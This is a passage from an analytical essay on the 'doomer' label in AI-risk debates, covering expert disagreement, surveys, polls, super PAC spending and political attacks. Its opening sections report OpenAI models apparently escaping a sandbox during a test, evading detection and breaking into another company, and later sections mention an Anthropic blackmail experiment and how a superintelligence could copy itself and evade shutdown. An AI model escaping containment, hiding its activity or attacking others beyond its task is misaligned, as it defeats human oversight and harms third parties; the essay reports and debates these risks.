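Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants and technology companies, supports part of this. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI had not truly sealed this one off. People also failed to watch it closely. Jackson and Ford (2026) say in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the earliest in late May.

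In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio instead treats such incidents as misalignment, meaning that AI systems behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He points out that the agents tried to evade detection and worked together towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if they can't contain this one.

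Both readings can be right, since the containment can be weak and the models can also try to get past it. But LeCun's claim that the models did exactly what OpenAI asked is hard to accept, because OpenAI asked them to do well on a test and nobody asked them to attack another company. The incident also fits Hinton's account better than LeCun's, because the models didn't need a desire to dominate anyone to break in, only a task that breaking in would help with.

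"Totally preventable" is less reassuring than it sounds. Swoboda and colleagues examine a general version of this argument, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so reducing those failings is enough. They reply that one can trace almost any technological harm back to somebody's mistake, so the argument is true but uninformative. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes but can't anticipate everything "a creative AI can do". Hinton also wants better containment. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to oversee it.

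### What LeCun changed his mind about

Most of the arguments LeCun made in October 2026 date from 2023. In Seoul on October 12, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets. The Korean report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also includes his argument that AI improves gradually in many separate areas, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and take over.

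LeCun has become somewhat less dismissive of what language models can do. In May he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". In Seoul he said they mostly reproduce existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large, because mathematics is mostly reasoning and a model would need skill with software to get out of a sandbox.

LeCun's account of the other side's motives has changed more. In 2023 he accused Amodei of trying to capture regulators. By October 2026 he was telling Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and "crazy", and that effective altruism, the movement he holds responsible for much of the alarm, was "super toxic". If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, which makes him closer to a Baptist than a Bootlegger. LeCun also told Axios that AI executives have an interest in "propping up the power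 of the products they sell", then told Forlini that their talk of extinction was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Both claims could hold if boasting about a product might help sales while predicting that it will kill everyone hurts them, but then it is hard to see the predictions as a sales pitch. Hinton, by contrast, is pleased that Amodei's company, Anthropic, warns about its own technology, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

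LeCun's financial interests have also changed. He left Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as a builder of "world models" for industry. These systems are meant to learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next. AMI Labs stands to gain if investors believe that language models are a dead end. But LeCun was already saying so at Meta, which made language models, so his new job doesn't explain his opinion.

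### Will there be time to intervene?

LeCun's off switch and his advice not to build anything unsafe both depend on people getting a chance to stop a dangerous machine. Swoboda and colleagues assess this idea, though they don't attribute it to him. They list several checkpoints at which people could intervene, by declining to build a superintelligence, keeping control of the resources it needs, stopping short of a fully automated economy, denying it access to weapons, or switching it off.

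On this view, every checkpoint after the first comes too late. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. The first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. New abilities often surprise developers, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that campaigners asked for in 2023.

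LeCun has a decent reply to the first half of this argument, which starts from a superintelligence that already exists. He expects a long series of weaker systems to come first, each of which would give engineers something to learn from. If he is right about the pace, there will be many more than five checkpoints. People would still have to notice when they had reached one, and OpenAI took weeks to grasp what its own models were doing.

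### Do experts divide into two camps?

Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out what separates such groups by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

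| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
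| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own and thought researchers should worry. These clusters roughly resemble the accelerationists and the doomers, but many respondents don't fit either label. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, at least 20% must have held both views. Many others share LeCun's doubts about current methods, but far fewer share his trust in the off switch.

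Field also asked how well the respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for the argument about subgoals. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

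Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers surveyed came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey, and the sample was small, so it may not represent the field.

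Field gave each respondent a short passage to read, either a warning about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and then asked for their opinions again. The 87 who reached this stage barely changed their minds, whichever passage they had read. They read for only a few minutes, so the result doesn't rule out Field's explanation for experts who have never encountered the arguments. But that explanation can't account for the view of LeCun, who has debated the arguments with Hinton and Bengio for years.

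## Does the label change how the public and politicians receive warnings?

In August 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, was about one prediction, a "rapid take-off" in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes superintelligent. Sacks said the leading models were instead getting similar scores, overtaking one another with each release and specialising in different skills. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he also welcomed the competition among five large American companies and admitted that the situation could change.

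This is a reasonable argument against one forecast, but it doesn't answer people who worry about what the competition does to safety.

In November, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. In January 2026, he warned that such pessimism could lose America the AI race, according to Fortune (2026).

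Campaign money arrived at about the same time. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, describes how Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million, funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and by Andreessen Horowitz. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the industry's super PACs call the AI safety community "doomers" and, in line with Andreessen's story of Baptists and Bootleggers, accuse it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

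### Coxon's resignation and the "hoax" posts

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and that he said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) quotes him as saying they were "gambling with our lives".

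Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from raising the company's value. His case doesn't fit well with the theory that warnings are a sales pitch. Fortune (2026) reported that two colleagues who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, backed some of his claims. Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

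The following weekend Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman supported him. Trump replied on Monday, September 14. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

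That question is awkward for Trump's allies because, if the rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them, greed is a bad explanation for why Amodei wants them. The super PACs say instead that Anthropic would profit from the rules.

In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) notes that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. So by mid-September Americans were hearing "doomer" alongside accusations of conspiracy and disloyalty, which makes it hard to separate the label's effect from that of the accusations.

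### Effective altruism and Amodei

The administration also attacked the effective altruism movement. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

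A week later, Trump's allies settled on Amodei as the face of doomerism. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained a memo circulating in the White House, written by one of Trump's outside political advisers. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly tying them to Amodei. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation".

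Anthropic's early staff and funders did have deep ties to effective altruism, and the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety. But Dario Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and calling him a founder is a stretch. Forlini traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill set up a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Republicans aren't the only ones who dislike the movement. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

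### Who spread the attacks?

Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to trace the campaign on X in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic. He is a party to this dispute because he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the AI evaluation organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

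All nine had been around for a while and spiked straight after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other political groups close to the industry. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think safety fears are industry hype.

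Johnston makes a good case that people with a financial or political interest helped spread the attacks. He doesn't establish that they coordinated, because accounts that share opinions would also react to the same news on the same day. He chose accounts that were already promoting the backlash, so his sample can't show how much of the whole conversation they made up. He writes that the effort is working "in many ways", but he counted posts, which doesn't show whether they changed any reader's mind.

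Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI. The Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that safety groups have more recently been paying for videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group that warns about superintelligence, sponsored an episode of a popular science show that drew 1.8 million views.

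Some of this material is as crude as the other side's. One YouTuber told an audience in Berkeley that a video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. He had found the detail in Anthropic's paper, but he chose the word to attract viewers. Sacks is right that people spend money to make the public worry about AI, but that doesn't mean the public would otherwise be content.

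### Has anyone tested the word?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies whether the word "doomer" is used. Field mentions the name-calling as a sign that the debate had turned tribal, but his survey didn't test its effect. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by showing everyone the same warning, introducing the speaker to some as a "doomer" and to others as an "AI safety advocate", and then asking separately whether the danger is real, whether the speaker is trustworthy and whether the government should act.

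Studies of other insults suggest what a study of "doomer" might find. In 2016 the psychologist Michael Wood tested whether calling something a "conspiracy theory" makes people believe it less. In his first experiment, 150 people rated a list of historical and speculative claims as no less likely when he labelled them "conspiracy theories" than when he called them "ideas". In the second, 802 people read a news article about invented allegations of corruption, and the label again made no difference. Wood, who had expected an effect, suggested that films had made conspiracy theories seem romantic, or that people now used the term so loosely that it no longer discredited a claim.

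Accusations about motive may do more damage. In 2018 the psychologist Ralph Barnes and colleagues showed scientific claims to 439 students and then to 199 other adults. They paired each claim with criticism of its evidence, a personal attack on the scientist who made it, or both. Personal attacks could lower people's opinion of a claim about as much as criticism of the evidence did, and allegations of a conflict of interest lowered it about as much as allegations of fraud.

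If these results carry over, "doomer" might have little effect when someone merely uses it as a name, and more when someone adds that doomers are "paid to be doomers" or belong to an industrial complex. This is a guess, because "doomer" describes a person, whereas "conspiracy theory" describes a claim. Barnes's readers also knew nothing about the scientists except what the experimenters told them, while many Americans had already heard a good deal about Amodei and his company from both sides.

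### Which warnings persuade people?

Tests of the warnings themselves are more common. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

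For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made what had sounded like conjecture seem real. The firm also tested a techno-optimist script, which did poorly. Participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem.

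This suggests that a warning persuades more people by relying on an incident than on a famous name. But Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and it didn't assign them to scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. And it wanted a message that would build support for safety rules, so it had less reason to improve the optimists' script.

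In a larger test for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

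Some of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take AI risk seriously, so many in their own movement would have liked a different result. But the result is easy to overread. Some theme has to come last in a ranking, even if every message is persuasive. The test also measured what would move people to act, and someone can believe in a danger without signing a petition about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. They also ran the test almost a year before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation.

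People who hear the whole argument may react differently. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. Afterwards the median estimate was 70%, assuming that AI development continued unimpeded. The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public. Still, most of the newcomers moved towards the view of the speaker they had come to hear, despite his reputation as one of the world's best-known doomers.

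### Did the attacks change public opinion?

Polls from before and after Trump's posts show little sign of a collapse in concern. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reports that in a survey that ended on June 1, 65% of Americans, including 66% of Republicans, said AI was advancing too quickly. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said in October that it was developing too fast. The two pollsters used different samples and slightly different questions, so the one-point difference is not meaningful.

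Forlini reports that anti-AI feeling seemed to grow once the administration began its campaign, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The attacks may not have caused that growth, since the campaign began within a week of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, which both got enormous coverage. The label could have increased concern, had no effect, or kept it from rising further. A national poll can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no comparison group that heard the warnings without the insults.

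Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most useful survey because it has separate questions about the danger, the companies and the rules. It found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

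Agreement with doomers is narrower than the first figure suggests. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously. Distrust of company leaders is also hard to attribute to the label. Altman and Amodei are among those warning about AI, but people might distrust them for warning too much, for building the technology anyway or for being rich. Researchers had found distrust of AI scientists well before the attacks of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports a national survey in which people rated AI scientists below climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI was having unintended consequences.

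Support for rules seems to depend less on fear of extinction than both sides tend to assume. Since 86% wanted safety standards and 73% were concerned about survival, at least 13% of adults wanted the standards without having that concern. Engagious found the same pattern in its first round, when participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If support does depend less on that fear, a label that made people doubt the extinction argument might leave most support for regulation in place.

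Any effect is most likely to appear as a difference between the parties, because Republicans have more reason to listen to Trump. The Annenberg researchers concluded in 2025 that AI had not become a partisan subject in the United States, "at least not yet". In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That 24-point gap is much wider than the five-point gap in June, but the June question was about speed and the September question was about severity, so the comparison can't establish that the gap grew.

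Republicans weren't simply following Trump, either. *Trump and AI* (2026), an unsigned online poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the day after the "hoax" posts. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation in AI and 18% put innovation first. Though 77% approved of Trump's job performance, only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. "Safety" sounds good and could cover anything from extinction to children's use of chatbots, so the 73% probably includes many people with no interest in Coxon's argument.

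### How politicians responded

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers also declined to follow Trump, telling the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said "It's not a hoax", and Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy talked about "The Terminator risk", that AI could become something like an independent species, which is close to what doomers fear. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the claim, saying the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years.

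The administration was hostile to both AI safety advocates and regulation, but the label did not necessarily cause its opposition to regulation. Basu describes that opposition as long-standing, and months before Coxon resigned, officials had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. They may have adopted "doomer" because it suited a policy they already had. Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money from the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now saw AI safety as something to embrace or resist.

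The super PACs spent heavily against candidates who wanted AI rules. Their main target in the June 2026 primaries was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored AI safety legislation. He lost narrowly, but the result is hardly evidence that voters rejected doomers, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill too. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* also quotes an AI safety advocate's claim that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. On the day Bores lost, Fiefia, who had campaigned against AI money, won his election in Utah.

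*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races that had been called by the morning after the November election. The side that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs supported lost nine of them, and $74.7 million of the $103 million they spent on those races went to the losing side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that the groups won all the races in which their side's victory was never in doubt, which let them advertise a better record. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival group that supports AI regulation, called this "a crushing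 blow" to the industry.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of the word "doomer". White's totals combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, and super PACs often run advertisements unrelated to the industry paying for them. In *Trump and AI*, 61% of likely voters disapproved of Trump's performance, and Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping several Democrats. A voter who turned against an industry-backed candidate over electricity bills might never have heard of doomers, or might have agreed with Sacks about them.
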